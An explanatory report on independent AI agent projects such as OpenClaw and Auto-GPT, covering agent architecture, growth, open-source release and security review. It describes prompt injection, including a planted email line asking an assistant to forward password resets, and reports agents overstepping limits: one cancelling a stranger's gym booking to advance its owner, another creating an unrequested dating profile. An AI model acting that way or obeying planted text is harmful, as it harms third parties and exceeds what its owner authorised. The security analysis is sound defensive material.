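# Independent developers and small teams releasing AI agents: openness, commercial pressure and safety review

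## What is an AI agent project, and who counts as an independent developer?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps, with limited human input. If a user asks about a full disk, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent with access to the computer can inspect the disk, delete files and write to the files' owner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build agents on their own models, but many agents come from single programmers, volunteers, university groups and young companies that have never trained a model. They write the software around somebody else's model and often publish it on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that one developer began in November 2025 and that had more than 360,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks from users) by May 2026, according to *Toward Securing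 AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, had collected 211 definitions of "agent" before he settled on a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, a database of deployed agents, looked for four properties instead of choosing a definition: the system can work from a goal without exact instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, pursues an objective, and plans over many steps. The two approaches mostly identify the same software, but they differ on borderline cases, which affects any count of agents.

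### The parts, and one trip round the loop

| Part | What it does | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Takes in text and returns an answer or a request for an action | The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Harness | Runs the loop, builds each prompt, carries out requests, applies permissions | The independent developer |
| Tools | Send an email, write a file, search the web, run a command | The developer, the provider or a third party |
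| Memory | Keeps facts and preferences between conversations, often in plain text files | The developer designs it; the agent and its user fill it |
| Skills | Add instructions and code for a new ability | Often a stranger |

A skill works mostly as advice, although it looks like a program. It describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses which tools to call as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it is used. Pirch and colleagues report that online marketplaces offer over a million skills.

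Suppose the owner of a small website has such an assistant in a chat app. She asks it to check her email for anything urgent about the site and look into whatever it finds.

1. The harness receives her message through its gateway, the component that checks who may talk to the agent.
2. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes from memory, the earlier conversation and her request. In OpenClaw, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the prompt lists skills only by name, description and file location.
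3. The harness sends the prompt to the model provider. The model returns a structured request to search the inbox.
4. The harness runs the email tool with her stored login and adds the result to the running list of messages. Her hosting company has written that the server's disk is nearly full.
5. The harness sends the whole list back, now longer. The model returns a second request, this time for a command that measures disk use.
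6. The harness compares the request with its permissions. Depending on the settings, it blocks the command, asks her to approve it or simply runs it. The output joins the list.
7. On the third call the model returns ordinary text: old log files fill most of the disk, and does she want them gone? Since the model has requested no further tool, the loop stops and the gateway delivers the reply.

Agent runs can be much longer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation lists a default time limit of 48 hours for one run. Over a run this long, the record of earlier steps outgrows what the model can take in at once, and the harness replaces it with a summary. A mistake or planted sentence that survives in the summary can affect what the agent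 does later.

### What the provider sells and what the developer writes

At every step in the example, the model only produced text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a request, and someone's code carries it out. For a few tools, such as web search, that code runs on Anthropic's servers. For the rest, the code belongs to the developer and often runs on the user's computer, under the user's accounts.

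Training a capable model takes data, specialist staff and a great many chips, and that cost once kept systems of this kind inside laboratories. Developers can now avoid it by renting a model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text for a fee. The core of the code they still have to write is small. Anthropic's documentation describes a loop that runs the tools the model requests and sends back the results, for as long as the model keeps requesting them. Anthropic also says it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its published formats for shell commands, file editing and control of a desktop or browser, so a hobbyist who adopts those formats starts with a model that already handles them well.

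Running an agent still costs money. The harness resends the whole conversation at each step, so if every step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text), *n* steps send *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. A hundred steps that each add 1,000 tokens therefore send about five million. Bolin describes how providers reuse computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, so that the model's work grows roughly linearly with the number of steps. OpenClaw runs on the user's own API key, so users pay for their own model calls, and the developer of a popular agent can gain thousands of users without paying for those calls.

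The model is also easier to replace than the harness. OpenClaw can call models that run on the user's own machine, and another project, Hermes Agent, can switch providers when its first choice fails, according to Nous Research's *Agent loop*. But replacing the model affects more than cost. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* concludes that evaluating the model alone is insufficient and that evaluators should test the model and harness together. A provider's safety results for a model therefore apply only partly to an agent that someone else builds on that model.

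### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

In step 4, a stranger's email entered the same list as the owner's instructions. Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. If the message about the disk had come from a thief and included a line asking the assistant to forward the owner's password resets, the model might well have requested that action.

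Providers mark text by source. OpenAI's interface, for example, gives each item in the prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should have. Such labels may make models more likely to follow the right instructions, but Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models still cannot reliably tell whose instructions count. He also distinguishes injection from jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection because they see it as merely an embarrassment for the provider.

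His "lethal trifecta" names the combination that lets an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send information out.

The website owner's assistant has all three, since it reads her inbox, anyone can write to that inbox, and it can send mail. Willison lists cases from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. But when users combine tools from several sources, as agents like OpenClaw encourage them to, no single vendor controls the whole product or can block every such route. Willison has little faith in filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

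A better model will obey planted text less often, but Pirch and colleagues argue that it cannot be the main defence, because nobody expects models to become immune soon. They compare the model to a user of an operating system. A well-built system protects its files even when someone has tricked the user, and a harness should do the same when someone has tricked the model. Standing instructions to distrust strange emails do not meet that standard, because they are only more text for the model to weigh. Limits that the software enforces come closer. IronClaw, a security-minded relative of OpenClaw, runs some of its tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what they can read, change or contact) with a list of permitted web addresses. NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, runs the whole agent in a sandbox.

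Partial limits on an agent leave gaps. If the website owner lets the email tool read but not send, the agent can still send data out through a shell command with internet access. Bolin states that OpenAI's Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, and that tools users add from elsewhere must supply their own protection. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful, and people who see constant approval requests get into the habit of approving them. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* favors convenience by default. For a single trusted operator, commands run on the host machine without an approval prompt, which the project calls intentional. The harness developer therefore makes a safety decision when choosing the default settings, which are the protections in force when a user installs the agent and changes nothing.

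### Three kinds of harm

The trifecta describes data theft, but agents can also do other kinds of damage, with or without an attacker. For example, a planted instruction can make an agent wipe a disk if the agent reads untrusted text and has permission to delete files, even if it can't access private data or send data out.

A *security fault* is a defect that gives someone access or power that the project's rules don't allow, such as a control panel that opens without a password. *Unwanted agent behaviour* is action the owner did not intend, with or without an attacker. For example, an agent might treat "look into it" as permission to delete the logs, and also delete the owner's only backup. In *deliberate misuse*, the agent works as designed for an owner who intends harm, for example by writing fraudulent messages to thousands of strangers.

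Reviews rarely cover all three. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) sorts the risks into prompt injection, harmful misoperation, malicious or compromised extensions, and ordinary deployment weaknesses. Harmful misoperation means unwanted behaviour without an attacker, which a search for software vulnerabilities would probably miss. None of the four classes covers a malicious owner. Pirch and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who reaches the agent from outside. An agent could do well under both schemes and still help its owner commit fraud. The main check on misuse is the model's training to refuse, but if the harness can call different models, the owner can try another provider's model when one refuses.

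Prompt injection falls between the first two kinds. OpenClaw closes reports of it as requiring no action unless they also show a bypass of its policy, authentication or sandbox. This is consistent with the same document's advice to users, which is to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance. But an attacker can use an email to make an agent do something destructive, such as deleting files, and if the default settings permit the action, the project will record no vulnerability. A project's list of security advisories may therefore omit attacks that harmed users.

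### Who counts as independent

Outside the big companies, four kinds of developer release AI agents, and they differ mainly in who could object to a release. A solo hobbyist writes, checks and publishes alone. A volunteer open-source team has several maintainers, who can accept changes and publish versions, so a second person could review a release, though usually without pay. An academic group often builds its agent to support a paper and answers to reviewers who judge the paper more than the software. A venture-backed startup can pay someone to test its agent, and has investors who expect growth.

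"Independent developer" here means a person or small team that releases an agent outside a large AI laboratory or established technology company. All four kinds can qualify, though a startup does so only while it is young and small. Codex and NemoClaw do not qualify even though their code is public, because the term depends on who decides on release. No headcount or funding threshold applies, so classifying a project is a matter of judgement. A project's status can also change, as when a weekend experiment gains maintainers, then sponsors, and later becomes a company.

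### How many there are

There is no complete count of agent projects. The most useful figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (December 2025), which collected 1,575 agent projects on GitHub and found more than 100 open-source frameworks for building them. OpenClaw was only weeks old when the study appeared, so it doesn't cover the imitators that followed. Li and colleagues list 31 OpenClaw-like projects, some small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller, but they selected these by hand.

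Stricter criteria produce much smaller counts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) limited its sample to projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026 and gave a model some real means of acting, which left 157. The paper calls this a fixed sample and does not claim that it is complete. By contrast, GitHub's *Octoverse* for 2025 reported more than 1.1 million public repositories that use a software kit for calling language models, including those where the model cannot act. None of these counts include work in private repositories, which GitHub says received 81.5% of contributions in 2025.

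So there were at least 1,500 or so public projects at the end of 2025, and there are probably many more now. None of these counts sorts projects by who made them, so the number from independent developers is unknown. Casper and colleagues did sort the 67 systems in their snapshot from the end of 2024, and found that 49 came from companies and 18 from academia. But they had no category for a person working alone, and they excluded AutoGPT, one of the first agents to become widely known, because their rules left out development frameworks.

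## How does a one-person agent project reach mass use?

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023 two people, working separately, released agents that became famous within weeks. Toran Bruce Richards, who led a small Edinburgh company with roots in video games, put Auto-GPT on GitHub on 30 March, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted the model repeatedly, using each answer to form the next prompt. According to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023), one request could do what would otherwise take several ChatGPT prompts. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, wrote BabyAGI, a short script built around a to-do list. The model did the first task, suggested new tasks based on the result and reordered the list, and the script repeated the cycle.

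By 3 April, Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub worldwide. On 12 April, thirteen days after its release, it had more than 33,000 stars, according to Know Your Meme.

Both programs were unreliable and tended to repeat steps or drift from the goal. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's front page, called the program experimental and warned that the main branch of the code "may often be in a broken state". People starred the project anyway, which suggests that they liked the idea more than the results.

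Nakajima later archived his script and used its name for a different experiment. Auto-GPT, now written AutoGPT, became a set of tools for building agents. Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026) gives it 187,900 stars on 1 November 2026, with 54 code updates that week but only 198 new stars. A blog post, Vibe Agent Making's *AutoGPT Got 100K Stars and Then What?* (2026), claims that the program people starred in 2023 no longer exists. The stars remain because they serve as bookmarks, which users rarely remove.

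### OpenClaw's first year

Before he began OpenClaw, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had spent 13 years building a PDF software company, sold it for a reported €100 million and stopped programming for a while. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, repeats his account that the first prototype took an hour and was his 44th project. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Рік лобстера або як OpenClaw змінює майбутнє вже зараз*, a Ukrainian profile, describes the prototype as a few lines of code connecting WhatsApp to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It took so little time because Claude Code already contained a working harness.

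Willison (2026) used the history of the project's front page to date each change of name. The project first appeared on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a "gateway for AI agents", and by 19 December, 25 days after it first appeared, Steinberger was describing it as a personal AI assistant. The name changed to Clawdbot in early January, to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw on 30 January.

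Anthropic had asked for the January name change on trademark grounds. The change came just after a post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, had brought the project to wide notice, according to the newsletter article *Agents Unleashed*. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the project gained 60,000 GitHub stars in 72 hours. During the renaming, according to OpenClaw, bots seized one of the project's account names on X within seconds. Steinberger then renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake, and bots took his old name too. Scammers posed as the project's engineers to sell a cryptocurrency token. Steinberger got help from contacts at X and a senior vice-president at GitHub, which most independent developers could not have done.

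The first count in the table comes from Willison's *4 posts tagged “peter-steinberger”*, and the 15 February count comes from Willison (2026). The May figures come from Panto, a software vendor, and the August figures from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. A commit is a recorded change to the code, and a fork is a copy of the whole repository that someone else can change.

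| Date (2026) | Stars | Other counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 January | 114,000 | | Willison |
| Early February | 145,000 | 2 million website visitors in the busiest week | Roytburg |
| 15 February | 196,000 | 10,000 commits, 600 contributors | Willison |
| Early May | 369,000 | 76,000 forks, 136 releases | Panto |
| 26 August | 388,000 | 81,000 forks, more than 80,000 commits | GitHub |

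OpenClaw gained about 20,000 stars a day at the height of the surge, roughly 2,200 a day between mid-February and early May, and fewer than 200 a day from then until late August. Search interest followed a similar course, peaking in March and falling a long way by the end of August, according to data cited by Franzen (2026) in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*.

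Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February and arranged for a foundation to take over the project's code. Version 2.0, at the end of August, added shared sessions and role-based permissions for teams. In November, the technology news site The New Stack interviewed Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, for the project's first anniversary. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) lists "wooing the enterprise" among the interview's subjects. Koc had started as an outsider whom Steinberger ignored. He told GitHub that he took up security work to get Steinberger's attention.

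### One person working at the rate of a team

Capable coding agents explain how much software one person can produce, but they aren't necessary for a project to become popular, since Auto-GPT spread quickly before they existed. In October 2025, the month before OpenClaw began, Steinberger wrote that he ran between three and eight copies of OpenAI's Codex at once, most of them in the same folder. In *State of the Claw*, a talk he gave five months into the project, he said he had used about ten sessions when models were slow and had cut this to five or six as they got faster.

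In autumn 2026, he estimated that 50 agents were working for him as he spoke, according to trend's *Chancen der KI*. He had also mentioned spending about $10 million on tokens in September alone. His October 2025 routine is a better guide to what an unfunded developer can manage, though he already had long experience by then.

OpenClaw averaged about 120 commits a day up to 15 February, and about 365 a day from then until 26 August. Commits vary greatly in size, and a high count can reflect rework as easily as progress. Still, a person who spent five minutes on each of those 365 commits would need about 30 hours a day. Koc gave a talk titled "How OpenClaw Ships Faster Than You Can Read the Diff" (a diff lists the lines that a change alters). According to the summary in TraeAI's *Vincent Koc*, he said that maintainers hit GitHub's hourly usage limits.

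Steinberger thinks people need to stay involved in the process. In his talk he argued against the "dark factory", in which a developer specifies a product at the start and agents build all of it unattended. He prefers to build a part, use it, notice what feels wrong and change the next prompt. He also doesn't accept contributions automatically, because an agent can't reliably tell which changes suit the product as a whole. This kind of review checks whether the software is coherent and pleasant to use, and would catch a security fault only by chance.

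The developer may also not know everything the product can do. Early on, Steinberger sent his prototype a voice message. He had written no code to handle audio, but the agent worked out how to transcribe it. He described moments like this as "magic" and as a reason to carry on. But testing only the features he wrote would have missed abilities like this one.

### How it reached people who could not read the code

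OpenClaw was free, while comparable agents cost money, and people used it through chat apps they already had. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish user's account of his first year with it, gives these as the main reasons for its success. Videos of OpenClaw finishing tasks by itself spread on X, TikTok and Reddit, according to IBM's *OpenClaw*. All Things Open recounts one popular story in which an agent negotiated thousands of dollars off the price of a car by email while the user slept.

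Moltbook, a social network for agents, came next. By the end of its first week, OpenClaw users had set up accounts there for more than a million agents. The agents' posts about consciousness and rebellion attracted people who weren't looking for a tool to automate their email. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, later said that humans had largely steered the agents into creating those stories. Viewers of this kind of demonstration see the best result somebody got and can't tell how many attempts failed.

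Installation was the only real obstacle. Willison thought the adoption remarkable "given the friction involved in setting it up", and the Xataka writer struggled with the command line. In Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*, Steinberger tells the news agency AFP that he deliberately avoided making installation simpler so that people would stop and learn what prompt injection is and that AI makes mistakes.

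Other people soon made the agent easier to install. In ACCESS Newswire's *OpenClaw* (2026), a press release from early February, a hosting company said that installing it yourself took 30 to 60 minutes of terminal work, while the company's own version took under 60 seconds. Volunteers helped newcomers install the agent at a gathering in Tokyo, and by March people were queuing in Shenzhen to have it installed. Steinberger told AFP that he worried about the "cottage industry" selling easier installation. But anyone could repackage the code he had published, so he could not make the sellers keep a step meant only to slow users down.

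The project was about two months old and had no organisation behind it when large numbers of users arrived. Steinberger told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was acting as his own legal and security team and had come close to deleting the project. The foundation was still only a plan in mid-February. In his talk about two months later, he said that banking paperwork was still delaying it and that the project needed full-time staff. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, by Osawa and Drew, also describes volunteers trying to keep up with demand. A company that expects a large launch can hire support and security staff beforehand, but Steinberger could not plan for this one because a forum post determined when it happened.

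### More contributions than anyone can read

Popular open-source projects usually gain contributors as they gain users. Volunteers submit proposed code changes, called pull requests, and a maintainer reads each one and merges or rejects it. The effort of writing a change used to limit how many arrived. Now someone with a coding agent can produce one in minutes without knowing the project, but the maintainer still has to work out what it does and whether it breaks anything else.

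Five months into the project, Steinberger counted close to 30,000 pull requests. The AI Corner, citing another of his talks, reported that after eight months more than 18,000 people had opened over 111,000 issues and pull requests, or roughly 450 a day. (An issue is a report of a problem or a request for a feature.) Almost 3,000 people had commits in the repository. Josh Lehman, one of the maintainers, told GitHub that some contributors had several hundred pull requests open at once, created by automated systems that searched the project for anything to fix.

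Steinberger calls submissions to the project "prompt requests". The maintainers often treat a submission as a statement of what somebody wants, then rewrite or finish the code themselves. Koc said a good proportion of the first-time contributions they merged came from people who weren't developers and had an agent write the change. Accepting these contributions is generous to newcomers, some of whom had found real problems. It also means people who could not read the code were adding to it, and the maintainers were the first humans who could understand those additions.

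The flood of contributions also undermined one way maintainers decide whom to trust. OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a person's changes the project had merged. According to Koc, people copied other contributors' pull requests to collect merges and look credible. One company used an automated pull request to advertise its product. False merge records matter more than the unwanted pull requests because maintainers review work less carefully when it comes from contributors they trust.

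The maintainers responded mainly by asking contributors for different evidence. Including the conversation with the coding agent and screenshots of the change working shows that a person thought about the change and tried it. Maintainers have also started using agents to review code written by other agents. Val Alexander told GitHub that he likes to run its Copilot tool on every pull request from an AI to get an explanation of each file. This saves reading time, but GitHub gives no figure for how many faults such reviews miss. Many vulnerability reports also seem to come from agents. Steinberger said that automated systems could not yet be trusted to settle every case, so maintainers still had to inspect these reports carefully.

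AI-assisted contributions also strain projects that never went viral. Niaura (2026) reports in *Developer Trends October 2026* that QGIS, a long-established open-source mapping program, put a moratorium on them, partly because of the load on its maintainers. AutoGPT's maintainers chose to keep accepting them, with written instructions for agents and automatic checks that contributions must pass. A ban would be awkward for OpenClaw, because its maintainers write most of their code with AI and its users are the people most likely to use agents to contribute.

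### How many people use it

Starring a project takes one click and does not require installing it. Download counts are a closer measure of use, but they can overstate the number of users. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) treats 4.7 million downloads in a week as 4.7 million people. But a person who reinstalls or updates the software may be counted several times, and so may a server that downloads it automatically. OpenClaw had published 136 releases by early May, so updates alone could account for a large share of downloads. *Agents Unleashed* mentions "millions of installations" within a few days of the January surge but gives no source.

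The best evidence of how many copies of OpenClaw were running comes from security researchers who scanned the internet for installations that owners had left exposed. Xataka reports 42,000 and Panto about 40,000. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) reports more than 135,000, but it is a machine-written summary and so weaker evidence. These scans can count abandoned machines and miss every installation behind an ordinary home router. Tens of thousands of copies were therefore running at some point, and the true number was probably much higher, but none of these figures measures active users.

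Use at work appears to be modest. When the OpenClaw Foundation announced a version for companies, it acknowledged that few organisations were running persistent agents nearly a year after the launch, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*. It also said that many IT departments ban such platforms entirely. The foundation was promoting a product meant to fix this, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but little reason to understate its own popularity.

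### Does the pattern repeat?

Auto-GPT and OpenClaw each began with one person publishing an unfinished program soon after models had improved. Impressive demonstrations spread online, and both projects gained GitHub stars faster than anyone could organise them. Auto-GPT became a sensation within days, while OpenClaw remained relatively obscure for its first two months. Had Steinberger known how popular OpenClaw would become, he could have used those months for a security review.

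Later small projects are harder to judge. The Xataka writer switched to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the startup Nous Research, and calls it an heir to OpenClaw. Hermes Agent could attract people who already knew what a self-hosted agent was and wanted a better one, so its growth would not clearly show whether an unknown project can repeat OpenClaw's surge.

In a press release, Reuven Cohen's company, Cognitum One (2026), claims more than 196,000 stars and 100 million downloads across his open-source projects, several of which are tools for building agents. If the figures are right, one developer can reach a very large number of machines through components that other software installs automatically, and many of the people affected may never hear of him. But the figures are the company's own totals for several projects, and they don't show how many people use any one of them.

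Most new agents never come near these numbers. Nobody has followed a comparable group of failures, so there is no way to tell from the famous cases what set them apart. Timing and luck probably matter a lot. Steinberger gave AFP another explanation, that OpenClaw "couldn't have come from those big companies" because they would have worried too much about what could go wrong. That is only partly convincing, since Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Manus were already on sale when he began. But he released a free agent that had wide access to its owner's computer and accounts, and that the owner could direct from a chat app, before those companies did.

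Large companies copied OpenClaw's design once Steinberger had shown that people wanted it. Meta released its Muse assistant in September 2026. Nat Friedman, head of product at the company's Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026). Friedman said that Meta built Muse from scratch but kept some of Steinberger's file names, and that it wanted to bring the same experience to billions of people.

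## Why do independent developers publish their code, and how does openness affect safety?

Meta's engineers could study OpenClaw's design closely because Steinberger had published all of its code. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, run, change and share the code. OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive, which lets a company sell a modified version without publishing its changes.

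### Why developers publish

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, from February 2026, Steinberger says he built the agent for fun and wants it to stay free without conditions. He had thought about selling a separate version for workplaces, but expected a conflict of interest. If a volunteer offered to add an audit log, a safety feature that records what the agent has done, he would be tempted to keep it for paying customers, which would leave users of the free version less protected. He also considered a licence that restricts commercial use, but thought the change would be very difficult with so many contributors. When Meta and OpenAI tried to hire him, he made it a condition that the project stay open source.

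He could afford to give the software away because he had already sold a company. He estimated that he was losing $10,000 to $20,000 a month on the project, while Fortune (2026) reported up to $10,000. The free release brought him job offers from two of the largest AI companies and messages from most big venture capital firms. Less famous programmers can hope for similar but smaller rewards. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that contributors promote their open-source work to gain status and that employers treat it as evidence of skill.

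One study is based on interviews with 11 people involved in an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. A moderator of the project said that closing the code would "kill the project", partly because the project would lose free help. OpenClaw received such help early on, when a stranger sent in code that connected it to Discord, a group chat service. Steinberger wasn't sure Discord support belonged in a WhatsApp tool, but he accepted the code and put his own agent in a public channel, where people could watch it work. He says this was when people understood the idea.

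Users also have reason to prefer open code in software that holds their passwords and reads their email. According to Fortune, Steinberger designed OpenClaw to run on its owner's hardware and keep its memories there in plain text files, instead of storing personal data in a company's cloud. With open code, users can check that the software works as described or rely on someone who has checked. One of the deepfake interviewees recalled a closed-source app whose author had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it. But even an open agent that runs on its owner's hardware sends the emails it reads to the model provider, unless the owner uses a local model.

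Some developers probably never deliberately decide to make their code open. Widder and colleagues found that people treated an open licence as the norm. GitHub's guide to choosing a licence lists only licences that permit any use, and includes a warning that businesses "won't touch a project" without a licence.

Open release is common among agents but far from universal. Of the 67 systems that Casper and colleagues indexed at the end of 2024, 33 had public code: 16 of the 18 academic systems and 17 of the 49 from companies. Nobody has a similar figure for people working alone, and closed projects by unknown programmers are hard to find and count.

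### Harness code and model weights

Most arguments about "open AI" concern model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model without its maker. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues that developers who build on somebody else's model can modify it in ways that increase risk, and will probably become better able to do so. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues for licences that forbid harmful uses, and considers control especially justified for models that are "difficult or expensive to recreate".

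That reasoning applies poorly to a harness, because a basic one is easy and cheap to write. Steinberger calls the agent loop the "Hello World" of AI, after the first exercise in most programming courses, and has taught it to a conference audience in Paris. OpenClaw contains far more than a loop, but a competent person planning fraud could do without most of it. Keeping a harness secret would delay such a person only briefly, whereas they could not replace the weights of a leading model that a laboratory kept secret. It is therefore a mistake to object to OpenClaw as though Steinberger had released a powerful model.

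Even when a harness is published, a model provider is usually still involved and can refuse service. Steinberger set up OpenClaw for a friend who wasn't a programmer and who soon upgraded to Anthropic's $200 subscription. Anthropic then blocked the friend because its rules did not allow that use of the subscription. He signed up with another provider, MiniMax, for $10 a month and carried on. Anthropic was enforcing a commercial rule, but somebody blocked for misuse could switch just as easily. If the owner runs an open-weight model at home, no provider can intervene, and the arguments about open weights apply in full. Steinberger warns against weak local models for a different reason, which is that they are easy to fool with prompt injection.

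### What changes once the code is public

Outsiders can inspect public code and fix it without asking permission. Early in 2026 a security researcher told Steinberger bluntly what was wrong with OpenClaw and sent a patch with the criticism. Steinberger says he "basically hired" the researcher. Companies later lent engineers to the project, including full-time maintainers from Tencent.

The licence also lets people remove protections. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) points out that giving up control over what others do with the code is more or less the purpose of such licences. The leaders of the deepfake project discussed adding a pornography filter and a watermark, but decided against them because anyone could take them out. One leader also feared that users would move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules. Another participant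 argued that restrictions would stop many people from making pornographic deepfakes, even if good programmers could remove them, because these people mostly cared about the result. His argument is stronger for agents, because a safe default often protects the owner, who has no wish to remove it.

Copies can be stricter than the original, as NemoClaw is, or can only claim to be. AI.com advertised a hardened, easy-to-use version of OpenClaw around the 2026 Super Bowl. Willison (2026) thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name. Customers can't learn from the original's public code what a company selling a modified version has changed.

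Developers can't recall code once they have published it. If Steinberger had deleted OpenClaw in January, as he nearly did, thousands of people would still have had copies. One person interviewed about deepfakes recalled that when GitHub removed a project popular with music pirates, its code spread more widely. A company that finds a serious fault in a hosted service can switch the service off for everyone, but OpenClaw's maintainers can only publish a repaired version. The fault remains on each machine until its owner installs the update.

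Attackers can also read the code, and each fix shows them where older copies are weak. In February 2026 the security company AISLE announced that its automated system had found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw within a couple of weeks. AISLE reported them to the project, but a criminal with a similar tool could have kept them secret.

Finally, no company monitors all the installations. A deepfake interviewee explained that apps running on a company's server can filter out nude pictures as users upload them, but software on people's own computers has no such checkpoint. The same is true of agents on home machines. UNU repeats the story of a man who discovered that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. In another case, quoted by Willison (2026), an OpenClaw agent found that an Australian gym's booking system let it cancel other people's reservations,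 and it removed a stranger from the waiting list to move its owner up. The stranger could hardly have known whom to complain to. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so using a major provider's model did not prevent this.

This last problem comes more from running the agent at home than from openness, because a closed program on the same computer would be just as hard to monitor. But the vendor of a closed program could build in forced updates or a remote off switch, which most owners couldn't remove, whereas any owner can delete such a switch from open code.

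### Do many readers make code safe?

Programmers have long argued that open code becomes safe because many people read it. Widder and colleagues quote a 2003 version of this argument, that other contributors would be unlikely to accept irresponsible code. The public record also shows who wrote each part, so other contributors can hold that person to account.

Steinberger makes a similar case from experience in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw website, where he writes that "open is how we get to safe at all." Outsiders filed more than 1,300 security advisories in under four months, and although the maintainers closed over half as invalid, others exposed real faults. The maintainers fixed flaws that let people bypass the login checks, sandbox and approval prompts. They also moved many functions into optional plugins, which left less code in the core for an attacker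 to target.

The post gives good reason to think that OpenClaw improved, but less reason to expect the same of other open agents. Steinberger calls OpenClaw the most-watched AI agent project in the world and says that researchers treat every vulnerability they find in it as a career trophy. They would get no such reward for finding one in an agent with 200 stars, even if its code is just as open. Steinberger also takes the fall in new reports as a sign that the software had become harder to attack, but public interest in OpenClaw had peaked in March, so fewer people may have been looking for vulnerabilities.

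Public code may also go unexamined. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Stanislav Fort wrote in February 2026 that millions of people were running OpenClaw while "very few have actually been auditing it". Fort is chief scientist at AISLE, which sells such audits, so he had a commercial reason to say this, and he gave no source for the millions. His evidence about who was finding faults is easier to check, because the published advisories name their finders. Of the 73 advisories published by then, AISLE was credited with 15 and Vincent Koc with nine, while about 600 people had contributed code. One fault AISLE found, in code that anyone could already read, let an anonymous caller get past the list of permitted phone numbers and give the agent commands.

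Contributors can add a feature without reading the rest of the project, and Steinberger does not read all of it either. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he skips "the boring parts", such as code that only moves data from one form to another, and reads the parts that touch a database. The many-readers argument dates from a time when at least the author had read a program's code. Coding agents write most of OpenClaw, so some of its code may have reached users before any human had read it.

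When outsiders find a fault, someone still has to fix it, and Steinberger complains that few of them send a fix. AI tools have made the problem worse by producing convincing reports of faults that don't exist. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports after receiving too many false ones. More readers can therefore create more work for maintainers without making the software safer.

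Even expert reviewers can miss many flaws in published code. OpenSSL encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and Fort describes decades of specialist review and millions of hours of automated testing on projects like it. AISLE's system still found 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. Fort compared OpenSSL with OpenClaw, which was less than three months old at the time.

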